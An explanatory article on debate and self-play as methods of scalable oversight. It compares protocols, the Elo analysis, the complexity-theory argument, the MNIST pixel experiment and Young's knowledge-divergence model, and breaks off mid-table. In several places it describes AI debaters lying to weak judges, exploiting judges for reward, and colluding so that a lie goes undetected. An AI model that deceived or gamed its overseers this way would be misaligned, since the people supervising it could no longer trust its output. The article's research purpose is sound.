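# Self-play and model diversity in the oversight of AI systems

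## Oversight with two AI agents, and the ways the agents can differ

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Developers train language models partly by rewarding good output, which requires a person or another model to tell good output from bad. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" One family of proposals adds a second AI agent. The first agent gives an answer, the second looks for flaws in it, and a judge weaker than either reads the exchange and decides. The second agent can be a copy of the first or a different model, and researchers disagree about which helps the judge more.

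Only some tasks need two agents. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by what a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism may be mistaken, so someone must be able to respond to it.

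Software development already has a version of this problem, because models write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. There is some reason to expect a second agent to review code well, because refuting a faulty change usually takes a few targeted checks, while writing a correct one takes a broad search (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*).

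### One bug under four protocols

Suppose a bank asks a model to write the function that pays out withdrawals. The function reads the balance, checks that it covers the request, pays, and then records the new balance. It works when requests arrive one at a time, and it passes every test. But if two requests for $80 arrive at the same instant against a balance of $100, the function can read the balance for both before it records a new balance for either. Both requests then pass the check, and the bank pays out $160. This fault is called a race condition, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses it as an example of a fault that people struggle to find when time is limited. In the bank's example, the judge is a smaller model than the one that wrote the function, and it reads the code and finds nothing wrong.

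In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, the author works without a second agent. It writes the function, the judge gives a verdict, and training makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked the judge for eight verdicts on each answer and used the share of favourable ones as the reward, so six out of eight earned 0.75. If the judge misses the race condition, it rewards the faulty function, and over many rounds training favours the faults this judge tends to overlook. *Judge hacking* means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of being right.

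In *consultancy*, a single agent argues for one answer before a judge, who may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. In the assigned form, experimenters run each question twice, and the consultant defends the right answer once and the wrong answer once. In open consultancy, the agent defends the answer it would pick itself. For example, the author might explain that the balance check rules out overdrafts, and the judge would hear no opposing argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer.

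*Debate* adds an opponent. Both agents receive the question, here whether the function is correct, and argue for a fixed number of rounds, in turn or simultaneously. The judge then picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The defender might point to the balance check, and the opponent might reply that two requests can pass it at the same time. If the defender answers that the database handles requests one at a time, the opponent can quote the line that opens the account without locking it. The judge could not have found the bug, but it may well be able to check one line. In the original 2018 game the agents state their own answers, which may be the same, while many later experiments assign each agent a side.

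In *proposer-critic debate*, one agent writes the function and the other assesses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instead set the critic's reward to 1 − *r*, where *r* is the proposer's reward, so a proposer with six votes out of eight gets 0.75 and its critic 0.25. Under that rule, the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the function, even if the function is sound. In one of the two prompts they tried, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward still encouraged it to argue against them.

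Elasky and colleagues order these protocols so that each adds one element to the one before. In the first, the judge sees only the task and the proposed answer, which is nearly the same position as a judge in RLAIF. Open consultancy adds a one-sided defence of the answer, and proposer-critic debate then adds a critic. Comparing the last two therefore measures what the critic contributes.

### Weights, data, ability and role

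The critic in the bank example could differ from the author in its weights, training data, or ability, or only in its role and context. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. Training data is the text it learned from. Ability is how well it does the task. Role and context are everything it is given before it starts work, including instructions, documents, and earlier conversation. "Model diversity" can refer to a difference in any of the first three, and a difference in one does not always come with a difference in the others.

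Two debaters can share a single set of weights. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role and reasoning hidden from the other side. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are also the same underlying model given different tasks.

Changing only the context can change what a model notices. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 open-source models. A copy that is shown the withdrawal function as somebody else's code may therefore find a bug that the copy that wrote it missed. But less context is not always better. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design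 review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. Some of these defects were omissions of decisions made in a scripted drafting conversation. A reviewer with that conversation caught 94.8% of the omissions, while the same model with only the document caught 62.4%. The gap is unsurprising, since a reader with only the document often can't know what somebody agreed to put in it.

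Different prompts do not guarantee usefully different results either. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) had three agents running on one model discuss 262 hard mathematics problems. The agents had different instructions (careful, critical and concise) and different degrees of randomness in their sampling. Their majority answer was right at best 63.74% of the time, compared with 67.94% for a panel with uniform settings. The panels had no judge, so the result bears only indirectly on the bank's critic.

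Training data matters most when a reviewer needs outside knowledge to see a fault. If the bank's function had no race condition but calculated interest by a rule that bankers do not use, the code alone would not reveal the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested bugs like this, including an insurance calculation that divides by a fixed 365 days where insurers count the actual days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model family reviewed the code. The experiment used only five such bugs, and one of the models tested had proposed its design. Model families also differ in weights and ability, so the result cannot isolate the effect of training data.

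Two agents with the same weights and data can still differ in ability. A common way to produce this difference is best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* arguments and a selector passes on the most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) entered Gemini Pro 1.5 with one sample and Gemini Pro 1.5 with the best of four as separate debaters that differed only in computation. Trębacz and colleagues similarly varied their reviewer's reasoning budget and found that cutting it reduced performance faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

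The opposite case is two fine-tuned versions of one base model, meaning versions given some further training on a narrower task. Arnesen and colleagues set snapshots of one Llama 3 model, saved at different stages of its debate training, against each other. The snapshots had different weights but had learned from almost entirely the same text. Two models trained separately from scratch on one corpus would be a more extreme case, because they would learn all their weights separately from identical data.

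The question of what makes a second opinion independent also arises in code review. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) distinguishes independence of model, context, criterion and responsibility. It does not assume that a different model must make different mistakes, and it proposes experiments to test which kinds of independence reduce shared failures.

### Debaters, judges and which of them are alike

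Either debater may resemble the judge as well as the other debater. In all five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge was a weaker or older model from the debaters' developer. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. Such a judge differs from the debaters in ability but may share much of their background.

A debater's model family may affect how a judge rates it. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, judges from Google's Gemini family rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general capabilities would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculated that a judge may prefer text from its own family. If so, a Gemini judge would give a Gemini debater an unfair advantage over a model from another family, whatever the two debaters' skill.

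When several judges vote, they too can be similar or different. Taking eight verdicts from one model averages out the chance variation in its sampling, but if the model does not understand race conditions, the eight votes will mostly repeat the same error. A different judge helps to the extent that it fails on different items, which means the two judges have a low *error correlation*. Judge models also differ in accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed the same debates to several judge models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate.

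### Self-play, cross-play and Elo ratings

*Self-play* means that two copies of one model play against each other, either in training or in testing. In training, the outcome of the game changes the model. The 2026 system of Kenton and colleagues played proposer in some games and critic in others, and both kinds of game updated the same weights. In testing, experimenters pit a finished model against its copy to see how often the judge picks the right side, and the model stays the same. Arnesen and colleagues did both, training debaters on debates that the model had generated itself and then measuring judge accuracy in matches between copies. A claim that "self-play works" may be about the training method or about the measurement, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the other.

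*Cross-play* matches two different models, or two versions of one model that have been strengthened in different ways. Researchers use it to rank debaters. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models with various kinds of extra computation, and ran a tournament in which no debater faced a copy of itself. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time.

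From the results they calculated *Elo ratings*, a scale best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected share of debates that the first one wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a debater has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent, about 64% with a 100-point lead, and about 91% with a 400-point lead. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. The rating also depends on the judge, because it measures how often a debater persuades that judge, not how often the debater is right. A win can be defined in different ways. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used Elo ratings in one condition for debaters who beat each other and in another for pairs who together led the judge to the correct answer.

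Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for when it defended the correct answer, $E^C$, and the incorrect one, $E^I$. This shows how a match between identical debaters can still inform the judge. Their overall skill is equal, but the one with the truth on its side may find its case easier to make. If both ratings in the formula belong to the same model, the expected accuracy of the judge becomes

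$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

If arguing for the truth gives no advantage, the judge is right only half the time. The 76% accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for model judges would correspond to an advantage of about 200 points.

### Three positions on the second agent

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, so that two equally capable agents face the judge and each can expose the other's falsehoods. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, ties the value of debate to how far the debaters' knowledge diverges. In Young's model, debate between agents with the same training data achieves no more than RLAIF with a single agent, so the agents need different data, not just different weights. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from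 incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. A copy of the proposer can serve as such a critic as well as a different model can.

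## The case for two copies of one model

When an answer survives a debate, the judge learns something only if the opponent was capable of refuting it. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They propose running both debaters on the same weights. This is an easy way to match them, because developers do not have to find two models of equal ability or match them again whenever training improves one of them.

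The idea comes from board games. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. If it recommends a move in Go, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then the best answer to that reply, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. The result is evidence about the recommended move because both sides played well. If a beginner had supplied the replies, AlphaZero could have won after almost any move.

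The comparison with Go is limited because the rules of Go determine who won, whatever the players argue, while a debate is decided by a judge who can be wrong. Kenton and colleagues draw the same contrast between their debate training and other self-play systems for language models, whose rewards come from reference answers or from the rules of a game. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to hack the judge.

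### One model on both sides

A single model can play both answerer and critic, as in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 system. Irving had already described this set-up in a 2019 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gives the procedure in code. One model writes an argument for each of two possible answers, and a judge model reads both and gives each answer a numerical score. The reward for the argument for answer A is A's score minus B's, and the reward for the argument for B is the reverse. If the judge gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, the rewards are +1.5 and −1.5, and both are used to update the same weights. The model therefore gets better at arguing for either side, and neither side can become stronger than the other. The progress update also supports the premise that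 debaters should be equally strong. When Anthropic paired debaters with different Elo ratings, the judge's accuracy fell considerably.

Irving and colleagues see another advantage in self-play, which is that it adjusts the difficulty of training as the agents improve. If two agents, Alice and Bob, both start by playing at random, Alice only has to be slightly better than random to win. Once she is, Bob has to improve to beat her, and then she has to improve again. Each agent always faces an opponent at its own level, so nobody has to design progressively harder exercises. A fixed opponent would be too strong to learn from at the start or too weak later.

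Two copies could also use each other's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater its opponent's activations from earlier turns, which would turn the debate into one agent competing against itself. If Alice tells the judge that the code is safe while her activations register a race condition, Bob could see the discrepancy. Copies are better suited to this because they encode information in the same way, whereas a different model would first have to learn how its opponent encodes it. In training, Bob would treat the activations as fixed inputs so that Alice could not learn to shape them to manipulate him.

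Sharing activations would make intentional lies easy to discover, but Bob would still have to convince a judge who cannot read the activations. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted debaters to be able to point to a specific thought and show it to the judge. That would require interpretability, meaning methods for working out what a network's internal computations represent, and in 2019 he considered the problem unsolved. Shared activations would also not help with honest mistakes, because a mistaken agent has no hidden thought to expose.

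### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on a question *n* symbols long grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The problems that such an algorithm can decide alone make up the class P. If one agent may supply evidence *x* for the judge to check, the class expands to NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

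An opponent extends the judge's reach again. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the judge can compare any two destinations but cannot search through all of them. Alice names a place, and Bob may name a better one. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can beat it, so she can only win by naming the best. In general, Alice wins a debate of this length if she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*:

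$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

Here *q* is the question, and *H* returns 1 if the judge sides with Alice. Often one reply is not enough. For example, Bob might propose Bali, Alice might object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob might answer that an express service takes two weeks. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula. Alice chooses the statements marked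 "there is", and Bob chooses those marked "for all".

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add small numbers and check whether a single number is prime, but cannot check the whole range. So the judge asks Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks she is lying. They repeat this until one number remains.

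| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to 15 being prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to put it somewhere for her numbers to add up. If she had truthfully said six, all of her splits could have been correct, and whatever Bob picked would have led to a number she was right about, so her best strategy is to be honest from the start.

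The method is useful when a range is too large for anyone to count. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 200 binary digits takes 200 rounds. The best exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps for that range.

Alice and Bob need opposed goals, because Bob has to want to find the false half. If both gained from a wrong total, he could pick a true half every time and the lie would go undetected. This is the problem of collusion. They also need to be strong. If Bob could not count primes and picked halves at random, he would find the false number in the 16-number example only once in 16 debates, and practically never in a 200-round debate. But the proof doesn't require Alice and Bob to know different things. Bob can catch the lie by doing the same calculation Alice did, so a copy of Alice can play his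 part.

This is the strongest theoretical point in favour of copies, but it makes the generous assumption that the players are optimal, meaning that they have unlimited computing power and make no mistakes. The theorem does not cover a case in which Alice says seven because she believes that 15 is prime. A copy of her may well believe the same, in which case it would find nothing to dispute and the wrong total would stand. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute a similar example, in which a debater claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The opponent can win by pointing to that swan, but only if the opponent can find it.

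Later theory relaxed the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which the honest debater has a winning strategy that it can compute within a set time, whatever its opponent does. Where such a protocol exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, and the paper treats this as a justification for training by self-play. But someone must first find a protocol for the question, and many everyday questions do not break down as neatly as a count of primes.

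Irving and colleagues found one such difficulty themselves. Halving also works for checking a long simulation, because Alice can state the results at the midpoint and the end, and Bob can say which half contains the error. But if the simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the outcome is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob with no single false step to point to. A related difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a false conclusion rests on so many steps that neither debater can find the faulty one.

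### Debating a digit with six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, or four in a harder version. They could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, and they could not alter them. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from small random sets of such pixels, and it chose whichever of the two claimed digits seemed more likely.

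Both debaters were search algorithms rather than trained models. They chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the most promising ones. Each ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge network during the search. The debaters therefore had the same skill and information, and differed only in which digit they had to defend.

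The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The scoring was also fairly strict towards the honest debater, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any one of the nine lies succeeded.

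Much of the gain depends on requiring the liar to name its digit in advance. In a looser version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch digits during the game. Average accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still above the results for random pixels but much closer to them. Committing the liar to one digit gives the honest player a single claim to attack, much as Alice's stated total does in the prime game.

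The experiment shows that two equally skilled players with identical information can help a judge who knows less than either. It gives no direct evidence that equal skill is necessary, since Irving and colleagues did not test a strong player against a weak one. They also did not test players who each saw a different part of the image, a case where the difference in knowledge might have helped. The judge was at a disadvantage because it lacked information the players had, whereas a human supervising a very capable AI system may have all the information and still fail to follow the reasoning.

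### What shared weights leave unequal

Two copies have the same ability, but one of them has to speak first. In the MNIST game, it was better to move second. Whatever plan would win for the player who moves first, the other player can use as well by ignoring its opponent's latest pixel, and it also gets the final move. The honest player's win rates show the effect:

| Pixels | Liar names its digit in advance | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
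|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |

The advantage is about three percentage points when the liar commits itself and 14 to 17 points when it does not. Language models show a similar pattern. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared debates in which agents took turns with debates in which they spoke simultaneously, and found that taking turns favoured the second speaker. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that language models are sensitive to "inconsequential features such as which debater had the last word".

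Copies at least make the advantage easy to measure. If the same model wins 55% of its debates against itself when it speaks second, over many questions with the sides assigned at random, the difference in skill cannot be the reason. Irving and colleagues suggest three ways to correct for it:

- In simultaneous debate, both agents write their statements for each round before seeing the other's. Neither has the last word, but the game may be noisier and harder to learn. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an extreme version in which each debater makes a single argument without ever seeing its opponent's, so it can only rebut the objections it expects.
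- In paired games, the agents debate the same question twice and swap the order, and the judge decides who did better overall. This is fair to both, but the judge has twice as much to read.
- Compensation points work like *komi* in Go, where the player who moves second receives 6.5 extra points. In a debate, the points would go to whichever position is at a disadvantage. The judge would need to give graded scores instead of simply naming a winner, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to elicit them.

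Graded scores would also discourage bad gambles. When only winning counts, a debater that is behind has a reason to gamble. It may search for a subtle argument that has a small chance of being important, which is useful, or it may make a misleading claim in case the judge misses the problem. If the size of a defeat also matters, the debater no longer has a reason to take a gamble that lowers its expected score.

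The other inequality is between truth and falsehood, and debate depends on it. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat and a third must decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, so Bob needs another lie that fits his first one and the rest of the picture. Each debater may reveal one pixel, so Alice can eventually settle the dispute. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won.

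It is less clear whether truth has this advantage elsewhere. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether it extends beyond statements that are easy to check. Even in the MNIST game, the advantage depended on the rules. In most of the successful lies, the player claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could reveal only the written parts of the image. An honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules did not allow it. People can also lose a true case through a simple misunderstanding. In one trial debate about quantum computing, Irving argued for the correct answer, but the judge misunderstood his framing of the question, and neither debater corrected the mistake.

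Language models may argue better for what they believe, whether or not it is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured models' opinions before the debates and found that they argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If both copies believe a false answer, the copy defending the true one may therefore argue less convincingly. The evidence is mixed, however, because in direct comparisons judges tended to rate arguments against a model's own opinion as higher in quality.

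The original game avoids part of this problem, because agents that choose their own answers earn no reward for defending something they consider false. Irving and colleagues assigned an honest player and a liar only to test whether honesty wins. But in the 2025 experiments, models that could choose a side tended to prefer the one the judge already favoured, even when they had held a different view. Two copies could then agree on an error the judge already favoured and have nothing to debate.

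### Cycles between honesty and lying

The complexity argument concerns optimal play, which self-play training still has to find. Game theorists call this goal a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that training has to converge to an equilibrium in which both instances of the agent try to help the user. Irving and colleagues hoped that it would, but *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that they neither formalised the game nor analysed it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a more exact standard, under which a protocol succeeds only if the answering agent is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium.

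Irving and colleagues described how training might fail to settle. At first, both agents learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, exposing lies no longer wins debates, and further training may erase the skill. One agent then tries lying again and wins, until its opponent relearns to catch it. Developers who stopped training at the wrong moment would end up with a liar, or with an honest debater that no longer recognises lies. In OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, Irving and Amodei acknowledged that self-play had no theoretical guarantee, although it had worked well in Go and other games.

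Other games show that the worry is reasonable. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat all the earlier ones, and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains why this can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again. It beats its previous version every time but never gets better. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports such cycles in agents trained by plain self-play on a variant of the game. Cycles arise especially often in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. Debaters in a simultaneous debate move at the same time, so using this format to counter the advantage of speaking second may make cycling more likely.

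Strong play may reduce the danger. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level of skill. Cycles are common among middling players and rare among the best, but an agent needs a varied population of opponents to get through the wide part first.

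Irving and colleagues proposed one such remedy, a pool of opponents saved at different stages of training. A debater that regularly faces earlier opponents that lie has to keep its ability to expose them. They added that a pool is not guaranteed to work and is not always necessary, since the first version of AlphaGo used one but later versions did not. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, compares various ways developers have chosen opponents. AlphaGo picked past versions at random, while AlphaGo Zero played against the best version so far. Another scheme uses the latest version 80% of the time and a random older one the other 20%.

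Some theory also favours a two-player game with opposed rewards. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that an equilibrium of such a game can be computed in polynomial time if the game is small enough to write out in full, whereas games with more players or partly shared interests are believed to be much harder. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) adds that players can reach an equilibrium by minimising regret, the difference between the reward they earned and what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. However, this guarantee applies to their average play over many rounds, and the latest version may still be cycling through strategies. Two different models trained against each other would have the same problem, so it is no particular reason to avoid copies.

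The pool does weaken the case for copies in another way. A past version has different weights from the current one and is usually a worse debater, so the two are no longer equally strong. The current debater may then win by telling a lie that its old opponent cannot refute, and training would reward the lie.

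## The case for debaters that know different things

If two copies of a model both believe that 15 is prime, neither will object when the other includes it in a count of primes. Irving and colleagues had presented identical weights as convenient because "symmetry between the agents' capabilities is easy to achieve". Young replies that identical weights also remove the benefit of debating, since the copies share the same false beliefs, and calls them "the degenerate case".

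In a purely theoretical paper from March 2026, Young compares debate with RLAIF only by how well the resulting output scores against a constitution, which is a set of written principles. Young derives a formula for how much higher debate can score.

### Knowledge as geometry

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that a single map turns every possible output of either model into an arrow in the same space. The arrows that one model can produce, together with all their combinations, fill a *subspace*, a flat region through the origin, like a line or a plane in three-dimensional space. This subspace represents the model's knowledge. If an output's arrow lies outside it, the model cannot express that output by combining things it has learned.

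Another arrow, *w*, represents the constitution. It has length 1 and points towards the ideal output. The more closely an output's direction matches that of *w*, the higher it scores. If outputs also have length 1, a model whose subspace contains *w* can achieve a perfect score of 1. Any other model can only get as close to *w* as its subspace allows, so its best score is the length of the *projection* of *w* onto that subspace. A projection is like the shadow an arrow casts on a tabletop lit from straight above.

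Suppose a good withdrawal function for the bank requires knowledge of both software and banking, represented as two directions at right angles. Let *w* extend 0.8 in the software direction and 0.6 in the banking direction, so that its length is 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A model with knowledge of only software scores 0.8, and one with knowledge of only banking scores 0.6. If they pool their knowledge, they can reach *w* and score 1, which is 0.2 more than the better model scores alone.

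Real models know many of the same things, and Young measures the overlap with *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already used, and the process continues until the directions run out. The subspaces are identical if every angle is 0° and have nothing in common if every angle is 90°. Two different planes through the same point in ordinary space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0°, and the second is the tilt between them.

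### How much the second model adds

A is the better model, B is the other, and *K* is A's score. To find out what B can add, Young removes from B's subspace everything that A's subspace already covers. The remaining directions are at right angles to A's subspace. The length of the projection of *w* onto them is *η* (eta), the *private information value*. It measures how much of the ideal output only B can supply.

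The two projections are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the best score that the models can reach together, which is √(*K*² + *η*²). Subtracting what A could do alone gives the debate advantage:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K$$

If *K* is 0.8 and *η* is 0.1, the joint score is about 0.806 and the advantage is about 0.006. If *η* is 0.6, as in the bank example, the joint score is 1 and the advantage is 0.2. Six times as much private information thus gives roughly 32 times the advantage. When *η* is small compared with *K*, the advantage is roughly *η*²/(2*K*), so a small difference in knowledge hardly justifies adding a second model. When *η* is much larger than *K*, the advantage is nearly equal to *η*. The advantage changes smoothly between these two patterns, with no threshold, although Young describes the change as a phase transition.

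When both debaters are copies of the same model, *η* and the advantage are both 0. Young treats RLAIF as a single-round debate in which the model assesses its own output, and concludes that the model cannot raise its best possible score by debating itself for more rounds.

Young states this result for models with the same training data, but the proof relies on identical subspaces. Identical weights guarantee these, at least while both copies have the same context, but identical data may not, because Young also counts differences in model size and randomness in training as sources of divergent knowledge. Two models trained separately on the same text could therefore still have different knowledge to contribute to a debate.

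The formula extends to more than two debaters. Each newcomer adds the square of its private information value, which measures what it knows that none of the others do, to the square of the group's score. The benefit shrinks as the group grows. Suppose the best model scores 0.6 and four more models join it, each with a private information value *η* of 0.4. The score rises to 0.72, 0.82, 0.92 and finally 1, so the gains are about 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. If each extra debater has a fixed cost *c*, Young shows that the group should stop adding debaters once its score reaches *η*²/2*c*. With a cost of 0.1 on the same scale, this group should stop at 0.8, after the second newcomer. In practice the gains would probably fall faster, because a newcomer is likely to know much of what the group already knows.

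### Three ways in which knowledge can differ

Young sorts pairs of models into three regimes. With *shared* knowledge, both models can reach the best output, and debate adds nothing. With *one-sided* knowledge, only one has the knowledge that the better output requires. With *compositional* knowledge, each has part of the knowledge that the best output requires, and neither can produce that output alone.

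Debate seems most naturally suited to the one-sided regime, because a model that knows about a flaw can reveal it to a judge who would otherwise never hear of it. Young connects this regime with *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows but does not say. Researchers usually approach that problem by examining a model's internal workings. Young proposes using a second model with complementary training data, because a debater that withholds what it knows may lose to an opponent that uses its own knowledge.

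But the definitions have a problem that the paper does not mention. Young measures the advantage of debate over the better of the two models. If one model knows everything relevant that the other knows, and more, it can reach the joint score by itself, so the advantage is 0, not positive as Young claims. In the bank example, if one model understands both software and banking, developers can simply train that model. Debate might still help them if they did not know which model to trust, but Young's formula does not include that benefit.

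Young's example of the one-sided regime avoids this problem only because each model knows something the other doesn't. Both models know direction 1, only A knows direction 2, and only B knows direction 3. The ideal output lies halfway between directions 2 and 3, so each model scores about 0.71 alone. Together they can score 1, an advantage of about 0.29. The example therefore belongs to the compositional regime.

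In Young's own example of compositional knowledge, the score is instead the lower of two marks, one for a quality that only A can provide and one for a quality that only B can provide. An output with just one of the qualities scores 0. This rule is reasonable for the bank, because a function is unusable unless it both prevents double withdrawals and calculates interest correctly. If A proposes an output with its own quality and B adds the other, the score is positive, whereas either model alone would have scored 0. But B has then improved A's proposal instead of attacking it, which a debater trying to win may not do.

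### When debaters stop pooling what they know

Young examines this conflict in a small game in which two models move one after the other. Each model can share its private knowledge or play safe with an answer that does not depend on the other's help. If both share, the output scores *R* = 1. If both play safe, it scores *P* = 0.7. If only one shares, their contributions are incompatible and the output scores *S* = 0.2. Both models receive the score as a reward, and a model that plays safe also earns an adversarial bonus, λ (lambda), which represents the incentive to win.

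| First model | Second model | Score | Rewards if λ = 0.2 | Rewards if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shares | Plays safe | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Plays safe | Shares | 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
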